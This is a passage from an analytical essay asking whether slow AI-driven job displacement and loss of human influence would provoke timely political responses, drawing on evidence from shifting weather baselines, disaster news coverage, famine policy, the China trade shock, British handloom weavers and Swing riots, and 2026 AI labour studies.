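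Marxism is Jedlička's best example. Industrialisation took decades, and Marx's account of it gave workers' movements a shared diagnosis and a programme. Marx's opponents organised too, and Jedlička connects the struggle to the major conflicts of the twentieth century, so the example hardly shows that societies adjust smoothly. The examples make conflict over AI seem likely. We can't tell from them how often opponents change a technology's course, because he chose cases in which conflict occurred and did not count the technologies that spread with little conflict. He presents the examples as aids to thinking rather than as predictions.

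Jedlička also accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades, and that a gradual scenario could run for a long time before unrest erupts "out of the blue". Some of the research he cites explains how unrest could erupt so suddenly. If each person joins a protest only once enough others have joined, anger can build for years with little visible protest, until a few more people turn up and thousands follow. A slow transition could then produce its own crisis through mass unrest, though nobody could predict when.

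Supporters of AI would have the same years to organise, so a slow transition doesn't necessarily favour opponents. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose jobs and investments depend on the industry and who defend its expansion. Early technical and legal choices also become harder to reverse as more firms build on them.

Kulveit and colleagues can still answer that AI would weaken strikes and revolts. Jedlička's historical cases can't settle this, because they all come from societies where employers needed workers and governments needed soldiers. A mill owner who replaced his weavers with power looms still needed people to run the looms. Hollywood's writers could pressure the studios because the studios still needed their scripts.

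Both sides could be right about different stages, since a slow transition gives people longer to act while they still have leverage. But early on, the harm is small and there is little evidence, so opponents would have to mobilise people largely with a forecast.

### When the shock comes too late

The pessimists want a shock because it would make people respond, but officials need time to agree on a plan, pass a law, find the money and hire staff. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that safety regulation would be harder if adoption were too fast for regulators to intervene in time.

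Suppose a shock comes when a quarter of the change has happened, and a working programme starts three years later. In a forty-year transition at a steady pace, the shock comes in year ten and the programme starts in year thirteen, with about two-thirds of the change still ahead. In a two-year transition, the shock comes after six months and the programme starts eighteen months after the change is complete.

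Governments can act faster in an emergency. Congress passed income support within weeks when the pandemic hit, and a government could send money to displaced workers in the same way. It would be harder to build new institutions that quickly, or to restore bargaining power that people had already lost. A late response can still help if the harm is reversible, as unemployment often is, but if people had lost control of the state, there might be nobody left who could carry one out.

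A pessimist can answer that forty years are no use to a society that never starts to respond. The comparison between fast and slow transitions then depends on how likely people are to start responding and how likely they are to finish in time. If, for illustration, a fast transition has a 90% chance of provoking a serious response, and that response has a 10% chance of arriving in time, the overall chance of success is 9%. If a response to a slow transition had an 80% chance of arriving in time, the slow transition would do better as long as the chance of people starting one was above about 11%.

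## Do people react to how much has changed or to how fast?

The two cases part first over whether people compare the present with the recent past or with a fixed starting point.

A toy model with invented numbers shows how much depends on whether people react to the amount of change or its speed. In the model, AI displaces 10% of a country's jobs at a steady rate, over either one year or twenty. Society starts work on a law once displacement is 2 percentage points above its average over the previous five years.

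In the one-year transition, society acts after about two and a half months. In the twenty-year transition, displacement grows by only half a percentage point a year, and the five-year average follows close behind. The gap between them reaches 1.25 points in year five and stays there. That is too small a gap to make society act, even though one job in ten has gone by the end. Society also never acts in any steady transition longer than twelve and a half years.

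Suppose instead that society acts once displacement is 2 points above where it started. In the twenty-year transition, displacement reaches that threshold after four years, with sixteen years left.

Laws take time to pass, so the table adds a delay of two years between the alarm and the law.

| Length of transition | Society compares jobs with the last five years | Society compares jobs with the start |
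|---|---|---|
| **1 year** | Alarm after 2.5 months; the law comes too late | Alarm after 2.4 months; the law comes too late |
| **10 years** | Alarm after 2.8 years; the law comes with 52% of the change ahead | Alarm after 2 years; the law comes with 60% of the change ahead |
| **20 years** | No alarm | Alarm after 4 years; the law comes with 70% of the change ahead |

The one-year transition always triggers an alarm, but the law arrives more than a year after the change is over, too late to be useful. If people judge by the recent past, the ten-year transition does best of the three, because it is fast enough to alarm them but still leaves time for a law to help.

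The model's result also depends on how far back people look. With an eight-year average instead of the five-year one, the twenty-year transition would barely set off the alarm, in year eight. Real job losses are uneven, so a bad year could push the gap above the threshold.

### How quickly unusual weather becomes normal

Some of the best measurements of how far back people look when judging what is normal come from research on weather. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) used 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted the tweets about weather in each county each week, and compared that week's temperature with the county's average for the same week in 1981–1990. Some counties had warmed since then and others had cooled, so the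 same cold week could be unusual in one county and familiar in another.

People tweeted more about the weather when a cold time of year was unusually cold for their county. But if the same unusual cold had returned for more than five years in a row, they no longer found it worth mentioning. They seemed to judge the weather against that of two to eight years earlier, with the more recent of those years counting most. Heat seemed to become normal even faster, though those estimates are less precise.

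People stopped mentioning the cold, but it still made them unhappy. To check whether they had adapted, Moore and colleagues scored the mood of tweets that did not mention weather. Extreme temperatures made these tweets more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure.

Moore and colleagues applied this baseline to a high-emissions climate projection for the rest of the century. Temperatures rise a lot in the projection, but a typical year is only slightly warmer than people would expect by then. About a quarter of years would seem cooler than normal to them.

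This supports the pessimists' idea of a shifting baseline and suggests that the shift takes years and doesn't require one generation to replace another. But a baseline of two to eight years reaches further back than the toy model's five-year average. If people judged displacement against a plain average of those years, the gap in the twenty-year transition would reach 2.5 points, and society would act in the fifth year. In a forty-year transition, the gap would stop at 1.25 points and nobody would act. Giving recent years more weight would make both gaps smaller. So even if people judge jobs exactly as they judge weather, the pessimistic conclusion holds for some slow transitions and may fail for others.

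Tweeting about the weather is also very different from making a political demand. Much talk about the weather is small talk, and someone who no longer comments on mild winters might still vote for a carbon tax. Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* points out that the study doesn't show whether the loss of remarkability changes what people think about climate change. It cites research from 2014 in which political orientation and perceived scientific agreement did more than temperature to explain whether people attributed a warm winter to global warming.

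Moore and colleagues made a first attempt to close this gap. They found that differences between counties in belief in climate change were correlated with how unusual the weather was relative to the shifting baseline, even after they accounted for total warming since the 1980s. They regard this finding as preliminary and warn that it covers only average temperatures, and that people may get used to storms, floods and wildfires less easily.

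They call their finding a "boiling frog" effect, after the story that Kasirzadeh also uses. Some nineteenth-century experimenters reported that frogs stay put if the water warms slowly enough, but modern biologists say the story is wrong. Frogs regulate their temperature by moving, so a frog in slowly warming water will climb out, while a frog dropped into boiling water dies. The behavior of frogs is not evidence of how people behave, so the story should not count for either side.

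### Making a gradual change look sudden

How clearly people see a gradual change also depends on how it is presented. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, published in a journal in 2025, Liu, Snell and colleagues told people about an imaginary town where residents skate on the lake in winter. They recruited 799 Americans online and kept 766 after attention checks. About half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the rest saw one showing only whether the lake froze each year. The researchers matched the graphs so that the trend was equally strong in both.

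People who saw temperatures rated the effect of climate change on the town at 6.6 out of 10 on average, and people who saw the lake record rated it at 7.5. The difference remained when the temperature graph included a trend line. In a later experiment with records from five real lakes, chosen for their strong trends, the average ratings were 6.7 and 7.8.

Another experiment, with 398 people, suggested a reason. Both graphs had a constant rate of change, but 73% of those who saw the lake record thought it contained a sudden shift, compared with 56% of those who saw the temperature record. People who perceived a shift also rated the impact of climate change higher. A statistical model designed to locate breaks in a series produced a similar error. Winter temperatures vary a lot from year to year, so a small rise can look like ordinary variation. A lake either freezes or doesn't, so a run of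 years without ice looks like a break.

This result is somewhat encouraging, because people reacted more strongly when they thought the change was sudden, even though no sudden change had taken place. If a better graph can provide the shock that a slow transition lacks, societies don't have to wait for a disaster to provide it. People who saw the temperature graph still gave an average rating of 6.6, above the middle of the scale, which suggests that people do notice a gradual change when they can see eighty years of it at once.

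Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their participants saw the whole record in one sitting, while people experience a changing climate one year at a time. The study took about two minutes and collected opinions, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have acted. Feelings about skating may also have influenced the responses. Replacing the labels "froze" and "did not freeze" with temperatures above and below 29°F made some difference when the trend was faint, but not when it was clear.

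The same method could work for jobs. A chart of the share of clerical work done by software would probably show a gentle slope, while a chart of whether the town's biggest insurer hired any trainee clerks each year might show forty years of "yes", then a few scattered "no"s, then only "no". But someone would have to draw the chart and persuade a newspaper to print it.

### Slow disasters on the news

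News organisations tend to neglect slow disasters. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, studied 5,212 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002. The evening news on the main American networks covered about a tenth of them. Using a regression, they estimated how many people would have to die in each type of disaster for it to be as likely to get coverage as a volcanic disaster that killed one person, holding constant the country, the time of year and the number of people affected.

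| Type of disaster | Share on the evening news | Deaths needed to match one volcano death | Share given US relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | About 30% | 1 | 27% |
| Storm | 14% | 280 | 17% |
| Flood | 9% | 674 | 22% |
| Landslide | 7% | 882 | 6% |
| Epidemic | 2% | 1,696 | 12% |
| Drought | 4% | 2,395 | 30% |
| Cold wave | 6% | 3,150 | 1% |
| Food shortage | 3% | 38,920 | 13% |

News coverage affected whether the American government sent disaster relief. Eisensee and Strömberg showed this by looking at disasters that coincided with the Olympic Games, which take up airtime but don't affect how much help the victims need. Such disasters were about five percentage points less likely to reach the news and about six points less likely to receive American relief. They estimate that a news story raised the chance of relief by around 70 points for disasters on the edge of being newsworthy, with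 a wide margin of error.

The figure for food shortages is the most striking, but it is also the least reliable because the data include only 38 food shortages. The paper's introduction also gives a figure of 40,000 deaths for droughts, but its table lists 2,395 for droughts and the much larger number for food shortages.

Speed explains only part of the ranking. A landslide can bury a village in minutes, yet it took 882 landslide deaths to match the news coverage of one death from a volcano, and it took more deaths in a cold wave than in a drought. How a disaster looks on television may matter as much as how fast it arrives. Eisensee and Strömberg quote Andrew Natsios, an official in charge of American aid, who wrote that slow disasters offer "fewer spectacular events to report on". Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a similar pattern in 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries.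 Attention went mainly to earthquakes, accidents and wildfires. Droughts, extreme temperatures and floods got less, although floods often come on quickly.

Governments can also respond to disasters that get no television coverage. American officials sent relief to 30% of droughts and 21% of earthquakes. A higher rate for droughts is to be expected, because they killed far more people on average. But the networks covered only 4% of droughts, so most of the droughts that received relief must have done so without appearing on the evening news.

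Officials sometimes have their own reasons to keep a slow disaster quiet. Grossman (2024) argues in *No relief* that leaders avoid asking for foreign aid in a drought because the request makes their government look incompetent. This fits DeLeo and colleagues' point that surprise lets officials escape blame. A minister could plead surprise if an AI transition took one year, but a minister who had watched graduate hiring fall for ten years could hardly announce an emergency without being asked what the ministry had been doing.

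Voters give politicians little reason to act early. A study summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2021) found that Americans reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, although a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of later damage. This is a problem in both slow and fast AI transitions, but it is worse in a fast one, where only preparations made in advance could be ready in time.

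### Famine and chronic hunger

*Hunger and Public Action* (Dreze and Sen, 1989) compares how India dealt with sudden and lasting hunger. India had no large famine in the four decades after independence in 1947, although its food output fell alarmingly several times. Dreze and Sen give two reasons. India had a relief procedure dating from the 1880s, under which the government creates paid work for people who can no longer afford food. It also had newspapers and opposition parties that would punish any government that failed to use this procedure.

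The procedure for declaring a famine was not enough on its own. In 1943, under British rule, the government of Bengal chose not to declare a famine because doing so would have obliged it to provide relief, and about 3 million people died. China had a good system for distributing food but no free press or opposition, and its famine of 1958–61 went on for three years without any public admission of it. Estimates of the extra deaths range from 16.5 million to 29.5 million.

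Yet India's press and opposition tolerated chronic hunger. In the mid-1980s, India's annual death rate was 12 per thousand, compared with 7 in China. Dreze and Sen calculate that this difference meant 3.9 million extra deaths in India each year, so about every eight years India's extra deaths exceeded the toll of China's famine. They argue that journalists can easily report people starving to death, while ordinary undernourishment shows up mostly in statistics and is rarely "big news".

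India had chronic hunger on a large scale for decades without treating it as an emergency. This is hard to reconcile with the optimists' view that societies react reliably once a harm becomes large enough. The neglect makes sense if societies react to departures from the recent past, because each year's hunger looked much like the previous year's.

But the hungry were also poor and often had little influence over newspapers and political parties, so their lack of power could explain the neglect as well as the lack of novelty could. The figure of 3.9 million covers deaths from every cause, including many that better health care would have prevented. And some critics argue that the food crisis in the Indian state of Bihar in the 1960s meets Sen's own definition of a famine, which would make India's success against sudden hunger less complete than Dreze and Sen suggest.

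Dreze and Sen's comparisons include two places that did act on chronic deprivation. China cut its ordinary death rate through public health care and food distribution, which Dreze and Sen link to its leaders' political commitments. The Indian state of Kerala achieved comparable results through public programmes, including food distribution that reached rural areas. Kerala was part of the same democracy as the rest of India, so a democracy can act on a lasting harm. Dreze and Sen also thought India's press and parties could learn to make an issue of chronic hunger, and saw some signs that this was already happening.

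Standing procedures matter for fast transitions too. In the toy model, no useful law passes during a one-year transition because drafting and passing one takes two years. India's officials could respond to a famine quickly because their predecessors had settled the procedure decades earlier. If a comparable programme for displaced workers were already law, the government could start paying them soon after the alarm, when about four-fifths of the displacement would be still to come. But as in Bengal, someone would have to make the government use it.

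### From weather and hunger to jobs and influence

People probably notice lost jobs more readily than warmer winters. A mild January does most people no harm, so they have little reason to remember it. A person either loses a job or keeps it, so job loss is more like whether the lake froze than like the temperature graph. Studies of how voters react to lost jobs are also much more relevant to this question than tweets about the cold.

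The weather findings apply better to hiring that doesn't happen. A graduate whose older sister also struggled to find work may think her own failed applications are normal. Like the people in the cold counties, she may still be unhappy about them without thinking them worth mentioning.

Displaced workers, like the chronically hungry, would give journalists little new to report, because each year's cases would look much like the last year's. But they might get a hearing more easily, because many would be the skilled professionals whom Jedlička expects to organise well. Governments also publish employment figures every month, so anyone can compare this year with twenty years ago. This kind of evidence has helped countries act on other slow harms, such as smoking and damage to the ozone layer.

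Loss of influence would be much harder to notice. Unusual cold kept lowering people's mood after they had stopped mentioning it, so a politician could still appeal to their discomfort. People who grew richer as they lost influence, as in the milder scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, might feel no discomfort. There is also no agreed way to measure influence, and the measures Kulveit and colleagues propose are useful only if someone starts recording them early. Moore and colleagues needed temperature records going back to 1981 to show that people's baselines had moved. If researchers began measuring human influence fifteen years into a slow transition, their earliest figure for comparison would already include those years of decline.

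## Does gradual job loss provoke a political response?

Job losses are a closer guide to an AI transition than weather or hunger. The United States lost jobs suddenly in 2020 and gradually in the 2000s, and its government treated the two groups of workers very differently.

### Two American job losses

American employers cut about 22 million jobs between February and April 2020. The president declared a national emergency over COVID-19 on 13 March and signed a relief law, the CARES Act, two weeks later. The law cost about $2.2 trillion. It sent most adults $1,200, added $600 a week to unemployment benefits until the end of July, and lent small firms money that they didn't have to repay if they kept paying their staff. Most people who qualified for unemployment benefits could collect more than they had earned at work. Later laws raised federal pandemic relief to roughly $5 trillion.

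The Senate passed the CARES Act late on 25 March 2020. The next morning, the Labor Department reported that 3.3 million people had claimed unemployment benefits in one week, several times the previous record. That figure was not yet public when senators voted, but they could already see the closed restaurants and empty airports.

The slower loss came from competition with Chinese factories, which grew rapidly after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) estimates that this competition eliminated 1.5 to 2 million U.S. manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, about a quarter of all the manufacturing jobs lost in those years. The damage lasted, and *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) attributes 55% of the fall in manufacturing employment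 as a share of population between 2000 and 2019 to import competition.

Congress already had a programme for these workers, but it made almost no difference. Trade Adjustment Assistance, which dates from 1962, offered longer unemployment benefits to people who lost their jobs to imports and enrolled in training. The same three economists compared areas with high and low exposure to Chinese imports between 1990 and 2007. In the more exposed areas, annual wage income fell by $549 more per adult, while government payments of all kinds rose by only $58 more per person. Trade Adjustment Assistance accounted for 23 cents of the $58. Most of the rest came from medical benefits, pensions, disability payments and income support, none of which Congress had designed for people hurt by trade.

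| | Pandemic | Chinese imports |
|---|---|---|
| **Jobs lost** | About 22 million | 1.5–2 million in manufacturing |
| **Period** | 2 months | 7 years |
| **Help for workers** | A $2.2 trillion law two weeks after the emergency declaration | Mostly existing benefits, worth roughly a tenth of the lost wages |
| **Prospects** | Most people expected their employers to call them back | Manufacturing had not recovered by 2019 |
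| **Places affected** | The whole country | Mainly factory towns in the Midwest and South |

We can't tell from this comparison how much speed mattered, even though the result seems to match what the pessimists would predict. The pandemic destroyed jobs about 500 times as fast, but it also destroyed more than ten times as many.

Workers who lost their jobs in 2020 were also harder to blame. Governments had ordered businesses to close, so it was difficult to tell a waiter that he should have chosen a better career, and paying him to stay at home helped slow the virus. A furniture worker who lost her job in 2004 was more likely to be told that she should retrain.

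Geography made a difference too. Every member of Congress had newly unemployed constituents in April 2020. By contrast, according to *AI versus the China Shock*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group think tank, 82% of American workers were in industries with no measured exposure to Chinese competition, and about 5% were in highly exposed industries such as toys and footwear. The ten most exposed local labour markets had 5.8 times the average exposure.

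The workers who lost out to Chinese imports also had less influence. Most of those in the highly exposed industries had no education beyond high school. Molly Kinder, who studies AI and work, suspects that Washington was slow to respond to the wider loss of factory jobs since about 1980 partly because powerful people rarely visited the affected towns. She writes that the Midwestern factory town was an "abstraction" to them, and that this took thirty years to change.

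Any of these differences might explain the small response to the China shock. The shock was also fast compared with a forty-year AI transition, since Chinese exports to the United States levelled off after about 2010. It could be as sudden as the pandemic for a town that lost its only large factory.

### A decline made of missing recruits

For individual workers, the China shock looks more like gradual displacement than the usual picture of factory layoffs. Autor and colleagues find that 56% of the fall in manufacturing employment between 2000 and 2019 came from fewer young people entering the industry. Most existing workers stayed in manufacturing until they retired, although their pay grew more slowly and they became less likely to move away.

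By 2013, the exposed areas had added enough jobs outside manufacturing to match the number lost in it. But the share of people with a job remained low, because the population had grown faster than employment. Many of the new jobs were in shops, restaurants and health care, and about two-thirds of the growth was in jobs in the lowest third of earnings. The new jobs went largely to young people, women and immigrants, and few former factory workers got them.

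A mayor who looked only at the number of jobs in 2013 might have concluded that the worst was over. This supports the pessimists' worry that a slow loss can disappear from the statistics even when the people who originally lost out have not recovered, although those people could still vote.

### How exposed places voted

*Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) compares elections, campaign donations and television audiences between 2000 and 2016 in places whose industries faced more Chinese competition with those in places whose industries faced less. To separate the effects of trade from those of changes in American demand, it isolates the part of the import growth that came from China's growing capacity to export.

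Exposed areas watched more Fox News, and campaign donations there increased from donors on the left and right but not from moderates. Exposed districts became more likely to elect a Republican to Congress in every election from 2010 to 2016, and the most conservative Republicans gained most. In presidential elections, exposed counties moved towards the Republican candidate.

The same economic loss made exposed counties with a white majority more likely to elect conservative Republicans, and those where most people belonged to minorities more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Moderate Democrats became less likely to be elected in both. The economists warn that splitting the data this way raises the risk of chance findings, and they call their evidence for a political realignment "strong though not definitive".

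These voters expressed their anger, but it took a long time to affect national trade policy. The first Trump administration imposed its main tariffs on China in 2018, over sixteen years after China joined the World Trade Organization. Autor and colleagues report that the promised factory jobs didn't appear and that consumer prices rose. Even so, voters in places that the tariffs protected became more likely to support Trump in 2020. Because the tariffs succeeded politically without succeeding economically, politicians have little reason to look for a better policy.

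This response was at least partly aimed at the right cause, since imports had put these workers out of work and tariffs are a tax on imports. But the tariffs came after Chinese exports had levelled off, and they did nothing to make up for the wages that workers had already lost. Some theories of voting that the 2020 study discusses also suggest that economic shocks can strengthen people's loyalty to an ethnic or national group. According to one of them, people who lose from trade may then demand more protection from imports and less redistribution, although redistribution could compensate them directly.

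### Weavers and threshing machines

Britain's handloom weavers lost their work more slowly. The cotton trade employed roughly 240,000 of them in the 1820s and fewer than 50,000 by 1850. Their earnings had started to fall well before most power looms arrived, partly because weaving was easy to learn and too many people had taken it up. That made it hard to say how much of their poverty the machines had caused.

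The weavers repeatedly petitioned Parliament to set a minimum wage. A parliamentary committee heard their evidence in 1834 and 1835, but MPs rejected a bill to regulate wages. In 1837 the government appointed a royal commission, which spent about four years on the problem and then advised weavers to leave the trade and keep their children out of it.

Parliament knew about the weavers' decline and investigated it at length. But most weavers couldn't vote, and many politicians thought that regulating wages would be useless or harmful. A sudden crisis might have pushed Parliament to do more, but ignorance was not the main obstacle. Many weavers joined the Chartists, who campaigned for working men to have the vote, and Parliament rejected the Chartists' petitions too.

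Farm labourers in southern and eastern England got more attention. Threshing machines had been spreading since the late eighteenth century and had taken over much of the labourers' winter work. In the autumn of 1830, after poor harvests, crowds broke the machines, burned haystacks and demanded higher wages, often in the name of an imaginary leader called Captain Swing. The riots spread across much of the countryside within months, although their cause had built up over decades. Jedlička expects a slow AI transition to produce sudden unrest of this kind.

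Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the Swing riots within 10 kilometres of each English constituency. In the 1831 election, constituencies with more riots nearby elected more politicians who favoured electoral reform. Aidt and Franck conclude that seeing the violence at first hand led voters to support reform. The new Parliament passed the Great Reform Act in 1832, but only after further unrest elsewhere, so the Swing riots were one pressure among several.

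The Act gave the vote mainly to middle-class men. Farm labourers still couldn't vote, and two years later Parliament made poor relief harsher. The authorities had already hanged 19 rioters and sent hundreds to Australia.

The labourers may have had more success against the machines. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale after the riots, a more favourable judgement than Jedlička's. The riots also led Parliament to pass a large reform, but it mostly helped people other than the labourers.

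### Jobs and AI in 2026

AI's effect on jobs so far looks more like the slowdown in manufacturing hiring than like the job losses of the pandemic. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen updated *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, their study of young workers in the United States. They found no widespread displacement, but employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The gap comes more from slower hiring than from dismissals.

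It is hard to tell how much of young people's trouble finding work comes from AI. In Free Systems' May 2026 essay *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, the political scientist Andy Hall points out that recent graduates used to have lower unemployment than workers in general but lost this advantage in late 2018, four years before ChatGPT's release. He cites research that links the change to a surge in the number of graduates. The surge doesn't explain why young people would do worse in the jobs most exposed to AI in particular, but it gives a good argument to anyone who wants to deny that AI is responsible.

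*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) describes three ways AI could reduce workers' share of income. Layoffs appear in unemployment claims, lower pay appears in wage data, and hiring freezes appear only in job advertisements, after a delay. Chen expects the freezes to come first and to be the hardest to detect, because a job that nobody creates is an "absence" rather than an event. This prediction comes from a theoretical model, but it fits the pattern among young workers.

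Layoffs get much more publicity than jobs that are never created, even when it is unclear whether AI caused the layoffs. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘The gains will be substantial’* that technology companies have used AI to justify dismissing thousands of workers, although many economists see little evidence of mass displacement. Snap, for instance, cut about 1,000 jobs in April 2026, or 16% of its staff. The public may therefore blame AI for some layoffs it didn't cause while overlooking jobs that were never created because of it.

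AI may also spread its harm more evenly than Chinese imports did. EIG estimates that the ten local labour markets most exposed to AI have only 1.2 times the average exposure. Exposed workers are better educated and better paid, and the best-paid workers in industries hit by Chinese competition suffered almost no lasting loss of earnings. EIG concludes that an AI shock would probably do less damage. However, its exposure estimates rely on GPT-4-era judgements about AI, and newer systems can probably do a larger share of these jobs.

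An even spread of job losses is reassuring economically but may be less so politically. The 2020 voting study by Autor and colleagues suggests that people recognised the harm from trade because it fell so heavily on particular industries and regions. If AI eliminated the same number of jobs evenly across the country, each town would suffer less, but no town would become a symbol of the problem. The pessimists' argument about scattered victims is therefore stronger for AI than for trade.

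Workers who lose jobs to AI may also have fewer allies than those who lost jobs to Chinese imports. Autor, whom Rogelberg quotes, says American firms experienced Chinese competition as purely bad news, but many will experience AI as a rise in productivity. A furniture manufacturer losing sales to China had a reason to join its workers in asking for tariffs, while an insurer that saves money by not replacing clerks who leave has no such reason to support limits on AI.

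### Telling people when AI will arrive

If people reacted to forecasts, they wouldn't have to wait for a crisis. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people do in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults, whom they randomly divided into four groups, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, including engineers, teachers and nurses. The date given was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The fourth group received no date.

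The participants then estimated when AI would take over their own jobs and other people's, said how worried they were, and rated several policies. A nearer date barely changed their estimates and didn't meaningfully change their support for retraining programmes or a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.

The effect on worry is less clear. The university's article says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but later says that only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about losing a job. The researchers suggest that people may have found the distant date more believable.

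This is a problem for Jedlička's hope that people will organise against a harm they expect. But reading one short text in a survey is very different from hearing the same warning for years from employers, relatives and politicians. The experiment also varied how soon AI would arrive, not how gradually it would spread, so it doesn't show how people would react to a slow transition already under way.

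### Three predictions about the backlash

In spring 2026, AI still wasn't a leading issue for American voters. Hall's Free Systems essay reports that AI had been rising quickly in importance but hadn't reached the top twenty issues. An April Fox News poll asked people to name the country's most important issue, and at most 1% gave an answer that could have been AI. State legislators had proposed bills on AI and work, but these mostly dealt with matters such as employee monitoring and automated hiring decisions.

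Hall distinguishes this anxiety from a backlash, in which voters demand specific and punitive policies. He predicts a backlash if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and there is a clear public story that AI is to blame. He admits that the two-point threshold is arbitrary, but he bases it on recent estimates, which suggest that each extra point of unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party by about one point. Two points would have been enough to change the result of the 2024 presidential election.

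He thinks people who still have jobs would react too. Research he cites suggests that people judge the economy partly by what is happening to others like them, so someone with a secure job might change their vote because a neighbour was laid off or a daughter couldn't find work.

Hall's prediction depends on speed because politicians face elections at fixed intervals. Suppose, as in the earlier toy model, that AI displaces 10% of workers at a steady rate, and that they all keep looking for work but find none. If this took twenty years, unemployment would rise by two percentage points in each four-year presidential term. If it took forty, the rise would be only one point per term, and less if some people stopped looking. The rise in a single term might then never reach Hall's threshold, though each president's party could still lose some votes.

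The China shock suggests that voters can react below Hall's threshold. Even 2 million lost jobs would be only about 1.3% of an American labour force of roughly 150 million, yet voting changed in exposed places and the country eventually imposed tariffs. The national unemployment rate can fail to predict a political reaction that starts in a few places, but the threshold may still be a reasonable guide to when a backlash would become national and fast.

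Saunders, in *AIPolitics 15*, largely accepts Hall's account of jobs but argues that a cultural and political backlash has already arrived. Opposition to data centres is one possible sign of it, though Hall notes that residents often object to any large building project near their homes.

Kinder expects a much faster political response to AI job losses than there was to factory closures. The people whose work AI can most easily do include lawyers, consultants and managers, who vote at high rates and know how to organise. She describes them as the neighbours, former roommates and donors of lawmakers, and predicts that the response will be "immediate, loud, and impossible to ignore".

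This is plausible, and it would weaken the pessimistic case considerably, because the outcome would depend more on who lost their jobs than on how quickly they lost them. But one of Kinder's examples shows that being close to power isn't always enough. She describes a senior official at USAID, the American foreign aid agency, who earned around $200,000 before the government dismantled the agency. The official was still unemployed and considering a teaching job that paid about $80,000. Neither her position in government nor the suddenness of the loss saved her job. The case is unusual, though, because the government had chosen to make the cuts.

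Kinder also worries that law firms will keep their partners and stop hiring junior staff. The professionals with the most influence would then keep their jobs and might earn more. They would have a reason to care if their children had trouble finding work, but they might help their own children rather than campaign for a new law.

Kinder does not think the government could simply repeat its pandemic payments. In 2020 office workers could stay at home while nurses, cleaners and delivery drivers kept working. AI threatens office workers first. She argues that paying everyone enough to replace a consultant's salary would leave too few people willing to clean hospitals. She therefore wants help targeted at displaced workers, which would require officials to decide who had lost a job to AI.

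Anton Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, also expects politicians to take up the issue, because voters already understand what it means for a machine to take someone's job. He thinks they find loss of control and gradual disempowerment much harder to picture. He worries that politicians will want to act before anyone has given them a workable policy.

He finds a problem with each of the main proposals. A universal basic income would support people but wouldn't restore the bargaining power they had as workers, and a government could later stop paying it. Giving everyone a share of computing power appeals to almost nobody who needs a wage. Encouraging AI that assists people goes against the industry's move towards systems that work alone. Legal barriers to using AI would slow adoption for a while, but countries that kept them might fall behind competitors.

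Leicht fears that politicians will instead adapt ideas they already like, such as tariffs or bans on automation at ports. In Kingdon's terms, a policy window would open and advocates would push through whatever solution they had ready. Something similar happened with the China shock, when tariffs were simple to explain and popular with the voters they were supposed to help.

### Late responses and wrong ones

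The three predictions are compatible. Professionals could quickly make job losses a prominent issue, as Kinder expects, without unemployment rising enough to cause the national backlash Hall describes. Politicians could then respond with one of the weak policies that worry Leicht.

In the historical cases, people responded politically to gradual job loss. The weavers petitioned for decades, the farm labourers rioted, and towns that lost factories changed how they voted. But none of these groups got much compensation for their lost work. These cases are also well known partly because people protested, so they don't show how many slow declines passed without protest. Protest seems least likely where employers quietly stop hiring across a whole country while the economy keeps growing.

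If a law on AI came as late as the tariffs on China, about seventeen years in, more than half of a forty-year transition would remain. That time would help displaced workers only if the law worked or politicians replaced it when it failed. The tariffs won votes without bringing back jobs, so politicians may have little reason to replace a similar law on AI.

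## Do visible shocks lead to coordinated action?

Pessimists about a slow AI transition assume that sudden harm prompts a response. If most shocks prompt no response, or the wrong one, then societies lose little when a slow transition doesn't produce a shock.

### Four kinds of disaster

Birkland's *After Disaster* is good evidence on this question because he started from types of disaster rather than from famous reforms, and followed what Congress and the press did afterwards. Earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents are all sudden, but they had very different effects on policy.

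After hurricanes, Congress mostly discussed relief, such as how quickly help had arrived and who should pay for it. It spent much less time on strengthening buildings or keeping houses away from exposed coasts. After earthquakes, it talked more about how to prevent future damage. Birkland attributes this to an organised community of seismologists and engineers with a federal programme to defend, which Congress had created in 1977. No comparable group pressed for measures to prevent hurricane damage.

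The clearest example of a visible shock leading to coordinated action is the Exxon Valdez spill of March 1989, when the tanker ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress had argued for about fourteen years over who should pay for such spills, partly because the House and Senate disagreed about whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. After the spill, television showed oil-soaked birds and otters, the public knew which company owned the ship, and environmental groups were ready to campaign. The Oil Pollution Act became law seventeen months later. It left the stricter state laws in place and required new tankers to have double hulls.

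The 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania frightened people across the country but released little radiation. Opponents of nuclear power saw a narrow escape, while the industry saw a reactor building that had contained the damage. Both sides were well organised, and Congress passed nothing comparable to the Oil Pollution Act. The federal regulator did tighten its rules, and the industry set up its own inspection body. American utilities also stopped ordering reactors, but orders had already been collapsing for years.

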